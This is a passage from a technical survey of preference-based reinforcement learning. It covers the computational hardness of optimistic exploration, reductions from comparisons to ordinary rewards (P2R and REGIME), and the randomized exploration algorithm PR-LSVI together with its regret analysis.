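Any graph can be written in this form by using one step per vertex and one feature per edge. For an edge between vertices i and j, give vᵢ a 1 in that feature, vⱼ a −1, and every other vector a 0. That entry of φ is then xᵢ − xⱼ, which is 0 if the two signs agree and ±2 if they differ. Adding up the squares gives

‖φ‖² = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all edges = 4 × (number of edges whose ends have different signs),

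known as the Laplacian form of the graph. To maximize it, the learner has to split the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible running between them. This is MAX-CUT, a classic NP-hard problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think that none exists.

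In a triangle with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3, the vectors are v₁ = (1, 0, 1), v₂ = (−1, 1, 0) and v₃ = (0, −1, −1). The signs +, +, − give φ = (0, 2, 2), with squared length 8. The signs +, +, + give zero. No choice of signs gives more than 8, because at most two of the three edges can run between two groups of vertices.

The triangle also shows why dynamic programming fails. The learner is in the same state after +, + as after −, −, but the best last action is − in the first case and + in the second. Dynamic programming finds only one best action per state and step. To solve this, it would have to treat every running total of features as a separate state, and the number of possible totals can double at each step.

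Choosing two policies is no easier, because finding the pair whose features differ most solves the same MAX-CUT problem. The difference is largest when the policies take opposite actions at every step, which makes it 2φ. For the triangle, the largest squared difference is 32. Dueling RL allows arbitrary trajectory features, so this problem can arise in its first round, when every policy is still a candidate and no comparison has made one direction more informative than another.

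The published arguments are less specific. Efroni and colleagues observe that their optimistic step maximizes a convex function, and they cite a 2017 paper by Atamtürk and Gómez for the fact that such problems are NP-hard in general. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) say that Efroni and colleagues showed the step is intractable even in tabular problems with known transitions, but they support this with the same general fact. A problem that is hard in general can be easy for a particular family of inputs, so this fact doesn't prove that the step is hard for the inputs that tabular problems produce.

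The chain proves it when the features can be arbitrary vectors. It doesn't settle the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own feature and the matrix A comes from the learner's visits, so we can't freely choose the numbers to match a graph.

### Preferences over whole histories

The history-dependent preferences that Chen and colleagues allow make planning itself difficult. Wu and Sun note that their sampling method for nonlinear models would work with such preferences without modification, but they know of no efficient way to plan for them, even when there are few enough states to list in a table.

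One approach is to add the relevant history to the state, which works when a short summary is enough. If a person wants a robot to turn off the oven before it leaves the house, the state needs one extra bit, which doubles the number of states. For a cleaning robot that should visit every room, the summary is the set of rooms visited so far. The number of possible sets grows from 1,024 for ten rooms to about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

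No method can avoid this for every possible preference, assuming NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. Suppose the cleaning robot has exactly as many steps as there are rooms, counting its starting room. It can visit them all only by a route that enters each room once. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is also NP-hard. The robot here already has the floor plan and knows what the person wants, so the only difficulty is planning.

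The example also rules out an efficient learner. Given a floor plan, a program could simulate the building and the person's answers, then run a preference learner on the simulation. If that learner always found a near-optimal policy in polynomial time, the program could find the route efficiently. An efficient algorithm therefore has to restrict the preferences it handles, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The usual restriction is that the reward is a sum over steps.

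### Hard subroutines and hard problems

Choosing the most different pair is NP-hard when features are arbitrary, so any algorithm that needs the exact answer is slow in the worst case. For searching the set of surviving policies, the only evidence of hardness in the literature is that nobody has found an efficient method. Neither point shows that the learning problem itself is hard, because another algorithm might learn equally well without that step. The argument about history-dependent preferences is stronger because it applies to every algorithm.

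A learner that sees reward totals has a simple way to avoid the optimistic maximization. The norm in Efroni and colleagues' formula comes from an ellipsoidal confidence set. The learner can replace the ellipsoid with a larger set that has flat sides and 2d corners, where d is the number of unknown rewards. For any policy, the most favourable reward function in the larger set is at one of the corners, so the learner can plan once for each corner and keep the best result. In the toy problem, this takes 40 runs of dynamic programming. To contain the ellipsoid, the larger set has to extend √d times as far as the ellipsoid in some directions, and the regret bound grows by the same factor.

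Efroni and colleagues instead add normally distributed noise to the reward estimate in each episode, much as Dueling Posterior Sampling does. Their algorithm also gives each state-action pair a bonus of about H/√n after n visits, to encourage the learner to find out where rarely tried actions lead. These bonuses don't cause the earlier problem, because the learner sees every transition and can track its uncertainty about each state-action pair separately. The noisy estimates and bonuses therefore form an ordinary table of rewards, and dynamic programming finds the best policy for it.

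An episode takes on the order of (SA)³ + S²A(H + A) operations, or about 10,000 in the toy problem, ignoring constants. Generating the noise accounts for most of this. A faster version regenerates the underlying matrix only when the determinant of A has grown by a fixed factor, which happens about SA·log K times in K episodes.

The noisy algorithm is tractable but has a weaker regret bound. With known transitions, its regret is of order (SA)^(3/2)·H√K, compared with SAH√K for the optimistic algorithm. The bound is larger by a factor of √(SA), or about 4.5 in the toy problem. Using the set with 2d corners increases the bound by the same factor. With unknown transitions, the bound for the noisy algorithm is S²A^(3/2)·H^(3/2)·√K, provided that SA is at least H. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a tractable algorithm can avoid the extra factor.

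An even simpler option is to skip the reward estimate and adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they appeared in high-scoring episodes. Each update takes little computation, but Efroni and colleagues warn that when exploration is difficult, this method can need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues studied the same kind of feedback in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021). According to Chen and colleagues, the paper drops the assumption that rewards belong to individual steps and uses optimistic exploration. Wu and Sun say it avoids the computational obstacle by assuming explorability, which roughly means that the learner has policies that produce data about every feature. They consider this assumption restrictive because it can fail even in tabular problems. For example, it fails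 if no policy can reach some state, because the learner then can't gather data about that state.

Learning from comparisons need not take exponential time in the tabular case either. Xu and colleagues' state-by-state method runs in polynomial time, given a person who can judge partial trajectories. Wu and Sun's 2023 algorithm was the first computationally efficient one with a worst-case regret bound of order √T from preferences. It adds noise, which removes the need to search for the most different pair. Wu and Sun slightly overstated the gap in earlier work when they wrote that no previous efficient algorithm had sublinear worst-case regret from preferences, even for tabular problems. A learner could run Xu and colleagues' method and then stick with the resulting policy, which gives sublinear regret under their assumptions.

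### When the learning problem itself is hard

When there are too many states to list, planning can be hard even if each step has its own reward and the learner knows all the transitions. Suppose an agent sets one of H yes-or-no variables at each step and receives a reward of 1 at the end if the settings satisfy a given logical formula. Finding the best policy then means finding settings that satisfy the formula, which is NP-hard. Efficient learning therefore requires structure that rules out such cases.

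One candidate assumption is that optimal values are linear. Let V*(s) be the most reward the learner can expect from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) the most it can expect after taking action a in s. The assumption is that both are linear in d known features, with the same d unknown coefficients. A learner that knew the coefficients would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the highest Q* in each state. Du and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under this assumption, a learner needs only polynomially many samples in d, regardless of the number of states.

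Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is not enough for efficient computation. Unless NP = RP, no randomized algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d can reliably find a policy within ¼ of the best. NP = RP would mean that randomized algorithms could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds even with deterministic transitions, two actions and a horizon proportional to d. It also holds when the learner can query the reward, next state and features at any state without first reaching it. Kane and colleagues describe this as the first example in reinforcement learning with function approximation of a problem that can be solved with few samples but, under the standard assumption that NP ≠ RP, not in polynomial time.

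The proof turns a logical formula into a decision process. Each clause of the formula involves three yes-or-no variables, and at most one assignment satisfies every clause. Each state represents an assignment, so 100 variables give 2¹⁰⁰ states. In each state, the learner sees a clause that the assignment violates and can flip any one of its three variables. If the clause is "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and all three are false, the solution must make at least one of them true, so at least one flip brings the assignment closer to the solution, but the learner doesn't know which. If only one flip is right each time and the solution is 50 flips away, a learner that guesses at random has a chance of about 1 in 7 × 10²³ of choosing correctly every time.

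Reaching the satisfying assignment earns a large reward. A learner that runs out of steps gets a random reward with an average so small that a polynomial-time algorithm will almost certainly receive only zeros. An efficient learner would therefore have to find the satisfying assignment to get the large reward. Kane and colleagues choose the tiny reward to make V* and Q* linear in a small number of features. They then reduce the number of actions per state from three to two by splitting each choice into two successive decisions, which increases d at most quadratically.

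Later work proved larger lower bounds under a stronger assumption, the randomized exponential time hypothesis. It states that even randomized algorithms need time exponential in the number of variables to decide whether a formula with three variables per clause can be satisfied. Under this hypothesis, Kane and colleagues derived a lower bound of d^(log d/log log d), up to constants in the exponent, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) raised the bound to exponential under the same hypothesis, again for deterministic transitions and linear optimal values.

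Both results are about learning from ordinary rewards, but the hardness also applies to learning from preferences. A program that receives rewards can turn them into comparisons, much as Chen and colleagues' adapter does with thumbs-up ratings. An efficient preference learner for every problem with linear V* and Q* would therefore also solve the reward version efficiently, which Kane and colleagues show is impossible unless NP = RP.

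Kane and colleagues' result does not cover linear MDPs. They list linear transitions among the few strong assumptions under which efficient algorithms for ordinary rewards exist. Their result therefore does not rule out an efficient preference learner with √T regret in linear MDPs, which include tabular problems.

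## Reducing preference learning to ordinary reinforcement learning, 2023

By 2023 ordinary reinforcement learning had many algorithms with good guarantees, some of them fast. The preference learners of 2020 to 2022 mostly didn't use them, because researchers had designed each learner and its analysis around comparisons. Wang and colleagues proposed a reduction, a procedure that turns a new problem into one that existing algorithms can solve. In their reduction, a small program converts the person's comparisons into the rewards that an ordinary algorithm needs.

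### From answers to reward labels

The program, called the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R), first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a permanent reference. It also initializes a confidence set with every candidate reward function. The ordinary algorithm then explores as usual.

Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R checks how much the remaining candidates differ on r(τ) − r(τ₀). If their values all lie within 2ε₀ of each other, it returns one of them without requesting comparisons. Otherwise it requests m comparisons of τ with τ₀, computes the fraction that τ won, and inverts the link function. If τ won 73% of the time, for example, the logistic link gives a difference of about 1. P2R returns that number as the label for τ and discards every candidate whose squared errors on the labels obtained from comparisons add up to more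 than ε₀²/4. All the labels are off by the same constant, r(τ₀), which doesn't change the best policy.

P2R uses its confidence set for a simpler task than PbOP does. PbOP uses its set to choose which policies to run, while P2R uses its set only to assess a trajectory that already exists and leaves exploration to the ordinary algorithm. If rewards are linear in known features, finding the largest disagreement within the set about a given trajectory is an easy convex problem.

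P2R also queries few trajectories. Each time it queries one, some surviving candidate is wrong about the new trajectory by more than ε₀ even though it fits all the earlier labels. By the definition of the eluder dimension, this can happen at most d times, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class with an unknown constant added to each reward function. This bound requires the earlier labels to be accurate to about ε₀/√d, which takes m ≈ dκ²/ε₀² comparisons per trajectory. The total is therefore about d²κ²/ε₀² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

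Because P2R inverts the link function, it has to know it. Wang and colleagues show why with three final states, where the best beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst about 90% of the time. The logistic link explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight segments explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the learner choose between the middle state for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best state and a 39% chance of the worst. The gamble is slightly worse than the middle state under the logistic link and slightly better under the other. (The published proof has the two chances the wrong way round, but the argument works once they are swapped.)

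### How much error the base algorithm can take

The labels are only approximate, so the base algorithm has to tolerate some error. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy when every reward it receives is off by up to g(ε). Suppose such an algorithm needs C episodes with true rewards. Setting ε₀ = g(ε)/2, they prove that with P2R it finds an ε-optimal policy from preferences in the same C episodes, using about

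d²κ²/g(ε)²

comparisons.

Any tabular algorithm tolerates reward errors of up to ε/(4H) if it is run with target accuracy ε/2 instead of ε. Such errors change the value of every policy by at most ε/4, so a policy within ε/2 of optimal under the erroneous rewards is within ε of optimal under the true rewards. Many algorithms for linear problems tolerate errors of ε divided by a polynomial in d and H.

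For everything else, Wang and colleagues give a general conversion. The algorithm replaces each reward with a random draw of 2H or −2H, choosing the odds so that the average equals the reward. A small error in the reward then shifts the odds only slightly. If the errors are at most 1/C and the algorithm runs for C episodes, the probability of any sequence of draws changes by at most a factor of e, and the chance of failure at most triples.

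The conversion requires many more comparisons than it appears to. With g = 1/C, the bound on comparisons becomes d²κ²C², which contains a factor of 10¹⁰ for an algorithm that needs 100,000 episodes. The number of comparisons is independent of the number of episodes only when the base algorithm's tolerance doesn't shrink as its episodes increase. Wang and colleagues present this independence as a strength of P2R. Even without the conversion, the environment can affect the number of comparisons. The tolerance of GOLF, an optimistic algorithm for general function classes, falls as a measure of the environment's complexity rises, and that measure reappears in the bound on comparisons.

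The bound on the number of comparisons also depends on the reward class. Adding the unknown constant raises the eluder dimension of a linear class by about 1, but for a general class, Wang and colleagues' bound on the new dimension grows like 1/ε₀. If the tolerance ε₀ is proportional to ε, the bound on the number of comparisons then grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

### When the whole procedure runs in polynomial time

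Wang and colleagues state that P2R is computationally efficient in one case, a tabular problem in which a person sees two state-action pairs and says which has the higher immediate reward. The base algorithm is UCBVI-BF, which adds exploration bonuses to a table of estimates and plans by dynamic programming. With this algorithm, P2R needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons.

In the toy problem, a target of ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible total) gives 20,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Single-step rewards differ by at most 1, so κ can be taken as about 5 for the logistic link. The formula then gives about a million comparisons, or 50,000 for each of the 20 state-action pairs. But a table doesn't really need the confidence set. The learner could label each pair once to accuracy ε₀ and store the result, which would take about a twentieth as many comparisons.

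P2R also assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent. One person asked 50,000 times which of two things is better will presumably keep giving the same answer, so the answers would have to come from many people, and the link function would have to describe how those people differ. Wang and colleagues raise this doubt only about an extension in which a person ranks K trajectories at once. The standard ranking model treats a ranking of many copies of the same two trajectories as K/2 independent comparisons, which they call improbable for a real evaluator. The same objection applies to P2R's basic procedure.

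When the comparisons are between whole trajectories, P2R produces only one label per episode, so it can't be used with an algorithm like UCBVI-BF, which needs a reward after every step. Wang and colleagues instead use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which keeps every reward function and transition model that fits the data well and runs the policy with the highest value under the most favourable combination. OMLE handles a very wide range of problems, including some in which the learner sees only part of the state, but nobody has an efficient way to find that policy in general.

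Wu and Sun therefore describe the reduction as potentially efficient, depending on the base algorithm. Efroni and colleagues' noisy algorithm seems a natural candidate for tabular problems, since it learns from episode totals in polynomial time. Combining it with Wang and colleagues' general conversion should give a polynomial-time method, though the number of answers needed would increase by a factor of C². Wang and colleagues do not work out this combination.

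They show that modifying the base algorithm can reduce the number of answers needed. A version of OMLE that fits the comparisons directly, instead of first converting them to labels, reduces the dependence on the reward class's eluder dimension from cubic to linear. But this version requires an answer in every round, including the rounds it needs for learning the transitions.

### Preferences that no reward explains

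P2R does not work when preferences are circular, because there is no reward to recover. For this case, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomized policy that no other policy beats on average. PbOP also looks for one.

The new approach turns the search into a game between two players, each controlling a separate copy of the decision process and unable to see the other's. Each player's payoff is the probability that the person prefers its trajectory to the other player's. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policy. Since the game treats both players alike, each one's equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner.

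If the person cares only about how an episode ends, as when judging a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it, existing algorithms can play this game. After each episode, the person compares the two final states. The player whose final state is preferred receives a reward of 1 at its last step, and the other receives 0. The reward for reaching a given final state changes as the opponent's policy changes, so each player has to be an algorithm for adversarial decision processes, in which rewards can vary arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Such algorithms guarantee low regret, meaning that no fixed policy would have done much better on average against the opponent's past play. When both players have low regret, a policy that picks one of the first player's past policies at random is close to a von Neumann winner.

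This method runs in polynomial time for tabular problems and linear MDPs, so it is "efficient" only in the sense that the exponents are fixed. In the tabular case, it needs about S²AH³/ε² episodes and as many answers to guarantee that no rival wins more than ½ + ε/2 of the time. For the toy problem with a limit of 55%, that is 20 million episodes. For linear MDPs, the bound is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷. Treating the toy problem as a linear MDP with 20 features gives about 10³⁰ episodes, which is roughly the number of deterministic policies that the earlier algorithms would have had to list.

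For preferences over whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt OMLE to search for an optimistic equilibrium. The number of samples needed is again polynomial in the complexity of the two classes, but the search has no efficient implementation. The cleaning robot's route problem shows that no efficient method can work for every such preference, assuming, as is usual, that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a learner could find a von Neumann winner by solving a standard single-player problem.

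### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Another way to reuse ordinary reinforcement learning is to learn the whole reward function first and then optimize it. Wang and colleagues decided against this because, without a good dataset to start from, collecting trajectories that reveal the reward everywhere is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), first circulated as *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues take on that exploration problem to make human feedback easier to collect. Their algorithm, REGIME, finishes exploring before anyone labels a pair of trajectories, so people can label all the pairs in parallel without waiting for the learner to train.

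REGIME first runs a reward-free learner, which explores until it has a transition model accurate enough to predict what any policy will do. It uses this model to pick N pairs of policies in sequence, each time taking the pair whose difference in average features the earlier pairs covered least, as in Dueling RL. These choices don't depend on people's answers, so REGIME can make them all in advance. It then runs each pair once in the real environment, has people compare the resulting trajectories, fits the reward by maximum likelihood and plans for the fitted reward in the learned model. People can label the same trajectories again for a different task if its reward is linear in the same features.

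To see why this works, suppose that the transition model is exact. Let φ(π) be the average features of policy π, θ* the true reward weights and θ̂ the fitted ones. The loss of the final policy π̂ is at most

‖φ(π*) − φ(π̂)‖_Σ⁻¹ · ‖θ* − θ̂‖_Σ,

where Σ records which directions the N pairs covered. The first factor is small because REGIME always chose the least-covered pair. The pair (π*, π̂) can't have been covered worse than the chosen ones, and their norms shrink on average like √(d/N). The second factor, the fitting error, is of order κ√d. The product is about κd/√N, so about κ²d²/ε² comparisons are enough, leaving out powers of H, the sizes of the features and weights, and logarithms.

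In a tabular environment, REGIME needs about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories. Zhan and colleagues calculate that Dueling RL needs the same number of pairs, with an answer for each one. REGIME needs only about κ²d²/ε² answers, which it uses to learn the reward. The difference is large when the environment is big and the reward is simple. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 5 reward features and κ = 5, the formula for Dueling RL gives about 80,000 times as many answers. In the toy problem, with total reward scaled to at most 1 and one feature per state-action pair, it gives only about 1.4 times as many.

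A variant for linear MDPs avoids dependence on the number of states. It estimates each policy's average features directly, without a full transition model, by treating each feature in turn as the reward and estimating the policy's value. It still needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² answers, but exploration takes on the order of d⁶/ε² trajectories.

Zhan and colleagues also study a setting where the person compares two actions in the same state by how much reward would follow if the learner played optimally afterwards. The relevant κ then depends on how much reward a single bad action can lose, which may be far less than the total reward of an episode. But the person has to know what optimal play would achieve.

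REGIME's weak point is choosing the pairs, which involves the same maximization that makes Dueling RL intractable. In the conference version of the paper, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this step takes most of the computation and suggest using gradient ascent. That may work in practice, but the proof relies on finding the maximum, and gradient ascent can stop at a pair far from it.

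However, the proof would still hold if the chosen pair only approximately maximized the norm, with a guaranteed bound on the error. If the pair's norm is always within a factor c of the largest, N grows by a factor of c². In a tabular problem, planning separately for each coordinate, much like using a confidence set with 2d corners, finds a pair within a factor of √(Hd). The step would then take polynomial time but require up to Hd times as many answers, or 200 times as many in the toy problem. Zhan and colleagues do not consider this tradeoff.

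Schlaginhaufen and colleagues add that requiring a reward-free learner is more demanding than requiring an ordinary solver, which only has to find a good policy for one given reward at a time. They also say that Wang and colleagues address neither the number of questions nor the choice of informative ones. The criticism about the number of questions is too harsh, since P2R skips every question whose answer it can already predict. They are right about the choice of questions, because P2R never selects trajectories for how informative they would be to compare.

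### Losses during learning and a poor reference

P2R and REGIME have PAC guarantees, which don't usefully limit regret during learning. REGIME's regret may be high because it selects policies for how much they differ, regardless of how well they perform. P2R could inherit low regret from its base algorithm, but only if the label errors shrank like 1/√T. The bound on comparisons would then grow in proportion to T, which removes the advantage of querying selectively. The version of OMLE that fits comparisons directly has a bound of order √T on the total regret of its optimistic policies, but it still relies on the intractable search.

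That bound also depends on the reference being a stored trajectory, which takes only one episode to collect, however often people view it. If each comparison required a fresh run of the reference policy, as in a live demonstration by two robots, the reference would add the same loss every round and regret would grow in proportion to T.

Even a stored reference becomes less useful as the learner improves. A reference drawn from a random policy usually earns little. Suppose τ₀ has a total reward of 2 and the current policy produces trajectories worth about 8. Under the logistic link, each of these beats τ₀ about 99.8% of the time, and measuring the difference to a given accuracy takes about 100 times as many answers as it would for two equally good trajectories. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis could replace the link function's smallest slope with its slope near the comparisons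 actually made. This would help little with a fixed, poor reference, because the link function is nearly flat near those comparisons. Wu and Sun instead compare each new policy with the one from the previous round, so the reference improves along with the learner.

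## Randomized least-squares value iteration, 2023

Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear MDPs is Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI). In every round, it adds random noise to its estimates, plans as if the noisy estimates were true, and compares the new policy with the previous one. It adapts an exploration method developed for ordinary rewards.

### Exploring with noisy value estimates

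Least-squares value iteration is dynamic programming that uses regression instead of exact averages. At each step, for every past visit to that step, the learner adds the reward it received to its estimated value of the next state. It then fits a linear function of the d features to these sums. The fitted function estimates Q, the total reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. In a linear MDP, the true Q of every policy has this linear form.

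Regression alone doesn't make a learner explore. Taking occasional random actions does, but it can be highly inefficient, as Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) explain in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. Suppose a learner must choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row to reach a reward. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes, and each additional choice doubles the expected number of episodes.

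Osband, Van Roy and Wen proposed randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which adds the noise to the value estimates instead. The learner draws the noise before the episode and then always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the noise raises the value of a distant state, the backward regression carries the increase to the first step, and the learner heads for that state throughout the episode. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) presents this as a computationally tractable way to achieve "deep exploration".

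*Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Russo, 2019) gives an equivalent description of the algorithm for the tabular case. The learner estimates rewards and transitions by averaging, adds normally distributed noise to each estimated reward, and solves the resulting decision process exactly.

Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, proved the first worst-case regret bound for this kind of exploration with function approximation. They draw the noise at step h from a normal distribution with covariance σ²Σₕ⁻¹, where Σₕ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all features the learner has met at that step. In a table, this gives a state-action pair a noise variance of σ²/(n + 1) after n visits. The regret over K episodes is of order

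d²H^(5/2)·√K + d⁴H⁵,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is √(dH) times larger than for the optimistic algorithm that Jin and colleagues designed for the same problem. The noise has to be large enough in whichever direction matters, and the learner doesn't know which one that is. It therefore adds noise in all dH directions, and the total is √(dH) times larger than it needs in one. Efroni and colleagues' noisy algorithm for trajectory rewards has a similar extra factor of √(SA). Zanette and colleagues leave open whether randomized exploration has to pay it.

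Their analysis also covers rewards and transitions that are only approximately linear in the features. If the linear formulas are off by up to ε, regret increases by a term of order εdH(1 + εdH²) per step. With d = H = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.2 per step, where the reward per step is at most 1. Wu and Sun assume exact linearity.

### One round of PR-LSVI

A preference learner has no per-step rewards to put into the regression. PR-LSVI therefore estimates immediate rewards from people's answers and, separately, future values from the transitions it has observed.

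For the rewards, the algorithm fits a vector θ̂ of length at most B by maximum likelihood. The fit models each answer using the difference φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰), where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along trajectory τ. A matrix Σ records the directions that comparisons have covered. It starts as the identity and grows by (φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹))(φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹))ᵀ after every answer. The algorithm then draws a reward vector θ̄ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance σᵣ²Σ⁻¹, so the noise is largest in the least-covered directions.

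PR-LSVI estimates future values backwards from the last step. At step h, it looks up the value just computed for each state that followed a past visit and regresses these values on the features of the visits. It then adds fresh normal noise with covariance σ_P²Σₕ⁻¹ to the coefficients. The regression uses the new policy's trajectory from every past round, including rounds without an answer.

The estimate of Q at step h is then

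Q̄ₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ̄ + ωₕ(s, a),

where ωₕ is the estimated future value. How the algorithm computes ωₕ depends on how well it has explored the features in question, which it measures by the norm ‖φ(s, a)‖_Σₕ⁻¹. Below a cutoff α_L, it uses the noisy regression. Above a second cutoff α_U, twice as large, it ignores the regression and sets ωₕ to H − h, the most that the remaining steps could possibly yield. Between the cutoffs it blends the two, so that the estimate changes continuously as data accumulate.

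Wu and Sun took this truncation from Zanette and colleagues. A regression with little data can return absurd values, which the backward recursion passes on to earlier steps. Algorithms that use exploration bonuses usually handle this by clipping every value to the possible range, which is safe for them because the top of the range is still an upper bound on the true value. With random noise, clipping shifts the average of the noise and can make high estimates less likely, which weakens exploration. The default value H − h avoids this problem because it is never too low and its use depends only on past data, not on the current draw.

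The new policy π⁰ takes the action with the highest Q̄ in each state. The comparator π¹ is the π⁰ of the previous round. PR-LSVI runs both policies, and a person says which trajectory is better unless the algorithm can already predict the answer well enough. Each policy runs twice, once when it is new and once as the comparator, so the total regret is essentially twice that of the new policies.

Wu and Sun draw a practical lesson from this choice, which is that pairing a trajectory from a recent policy with one from an older policy makes the two less likely to be nearly identical. In earlier deep-learning work, such as a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, both trajectories came from the same policy, and a policy's trajectories become more alike as it becomes less random.

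### Noise that adds up over steps

The optimistic algorithms had to maximize an uncertainty bonus such as ‖φ(τ)‖_Σ⁻¹, which belongs to a whole trajectory and doesn't split into one part per step. PR-LSVI replaces the bonus with a random draw, which does split:

φ(τ)·θ̄ = φ(s₁, a₁)·θ̄ + … + φ(s_H, a_H)·θ̄.

Once the algorithm has drawn θ̄, every state-action pair has a numerical reward, so the algorithm can plan with dynamic programming. The draw still reflects uncertainty about whole trajectories, because the noise in the estimated reward difference between any two trajectories has standard deviation σᵣ‖φ(τ) − φ(τ′)‖_Σ⁻¹. An optimistic bonus for that pair would be the same size, up to a constant.

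Noise added to the rewards of individual steps can reflect how precisely their total is known. Suppose two steps have one feature each, and the learner has made 100 comparisons between a trajectory that contains both steps and one that contains neither. These comparisons give a good estimate of the sum of the two rewards but no information about how the sum divides. With σᵣ = 1, the noise on each step's reward has a standard deviation of 0.71, so either step can look much better or worse than it is. But noise that raises one step's reward lowers the other's by nearly the same amount, so the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.10. Separate confidence intervals for the two steps can't represent this dependence.

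The sign chain, where choosing the most uncertain policy meant solving MAX-CUT, becomes trivial. The learner chooses a sign xₕ at each step, and the total sampled reward is the sum of xₕ(vₕ·θ̄), so the best xₕ is the sign of vₕ·θ̄, regardless of the other steps. For the triangle, a draw of θ̄ = (0.3, 1.2, −0.5) gives products of −0.2, 0.9 and −0.7. The resulting policy is −, +, −, which cuts two of the three edges, the maximum.

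Sampling doesn't solve MAX-CUT in general. On a graph of four vertices that are all joined to each other, a learner with no data and θ̂ = 0 finds a best split, which cuts four of the six edges, in about 65% of draws. The other draws produce a split that cuts three. PR-LSVI can use such a procedure, unlike an algorithm that needs the exact maximum every time, because its regret bound only requires the noise to favour good policies often enough.

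### Optimism in one round out of forty

For ordinary rewards, a round is optimistic if the planner's estimate of its policy's value is at least V*, the value of the best policy. This definition doesn't suit comparisons, which don't determine the absolute level of rewards.

Wu and Sun therefore measure everything relative to the comparator. Let V̄ be the value that the planner assigns to the new policy, and let Ṽ be the value of the comparator under the sampled rewards and the true transitions. (Ṽ appears only in the proof, and the learner never computes it.) A round is optimistic if

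V̄ − Ṽ ≥ V* − V(π¹),

which means that the new policy's estimated lead over the comparator is at least as large as the best policy's true lead. In such a round, the loss from running the new policy is at most the error in its estimated lead.

Considering the rewards alone, a round of PR-LSVI is optimistic with a probability of at least about 16%, because the standard deviation of the added noise equals the largest plausible error in the fitted rewards. Suppose that the best policy leads the comparator by 1, but the fitted rewards put the lead at 0.4 and the confidence bound allows an error of 0.6. PR-LSVI then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The sampled lead reaches 1 when the noise is at least one standard deviation above zero, which has a probability of about 16%.

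The future values need more noise because their errors build up over the episode. The regression errors at all H steps may have the same sign, while the noise is independent from step to step and partly cancels. If every step has an error of e, the total error is He, but noise with standard deviation e at each step has a total standard deviation of only √H·e. With H = 10, the total noise must be at least 3.2 standard deviations above zero to offset the error, which happens less than once in 1,000 draws. Making the noise at each step √H times larger brings the probability back to 16%. The sampled rewards don't need this correction, since a single draw of θ̄ covers the whole trajectory.

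Zanette and colleagues need only one such event, so their algorithm is optimistic with probability at least 0.16, or about one episode in six. PR-LSVI needs the reward noise and the transition noise to both be high enough in the same round. The two are independent, so Wu and Sun get a probability of at least 0.16², or about one round in 40.

To show that the learner also loses little in rounds that aren't optimistic, Wu and Sun adapt an argument from the earlier proof. They consider what would happen if the noise were drawn again. Averaged over the optimistic redraws, the estimated lead is at least the best policy's true lead. The learner's actual estimate is at least the lowest that any plausible noise could produce. It therefore falls short of the best policy's true lead by at most the average distance between an optimistic redraw and that lowest value. This distance is essentially never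 negative, so averaging it over all redraws and dividing by the probability of optimism can only give a larger number. The shortfall is thus at most about 40 times the typical spread of the noisy estimates, and this spread shrinks as data accumulate. A bound that ignores constants omits the factor of 40, though it would matter in practice.

All of this requires the comparator to be independent of the current noise. The 16% figure applies when the best policy and the comparator are both fixed before the learner draws θ̄. If the learner instead knew the transitions and used the current greedy policy as the comparator, the best policy's sampled lead over it could never be positive, because the greedy policy has the highest reward under θ̄. The best policy's true lead is never negative, so no draw could be optimistic unless the comparator was already optimal.

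The previous round's policy meets the requirement because the learner chose it before drawing the new noise. A fixed policy would also meet it, but the regret would be linear. A policy computed from a second, independent draw, as in Dueling Posterior Sampling, should also work, but the learner would have to plan twice per round.

### The regret theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of PR-LSVI over T rounds is at most

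ε·T·√d + d³H^(5/2)·γ·√T + d^(17/2)·H^(11/2)·γ³,

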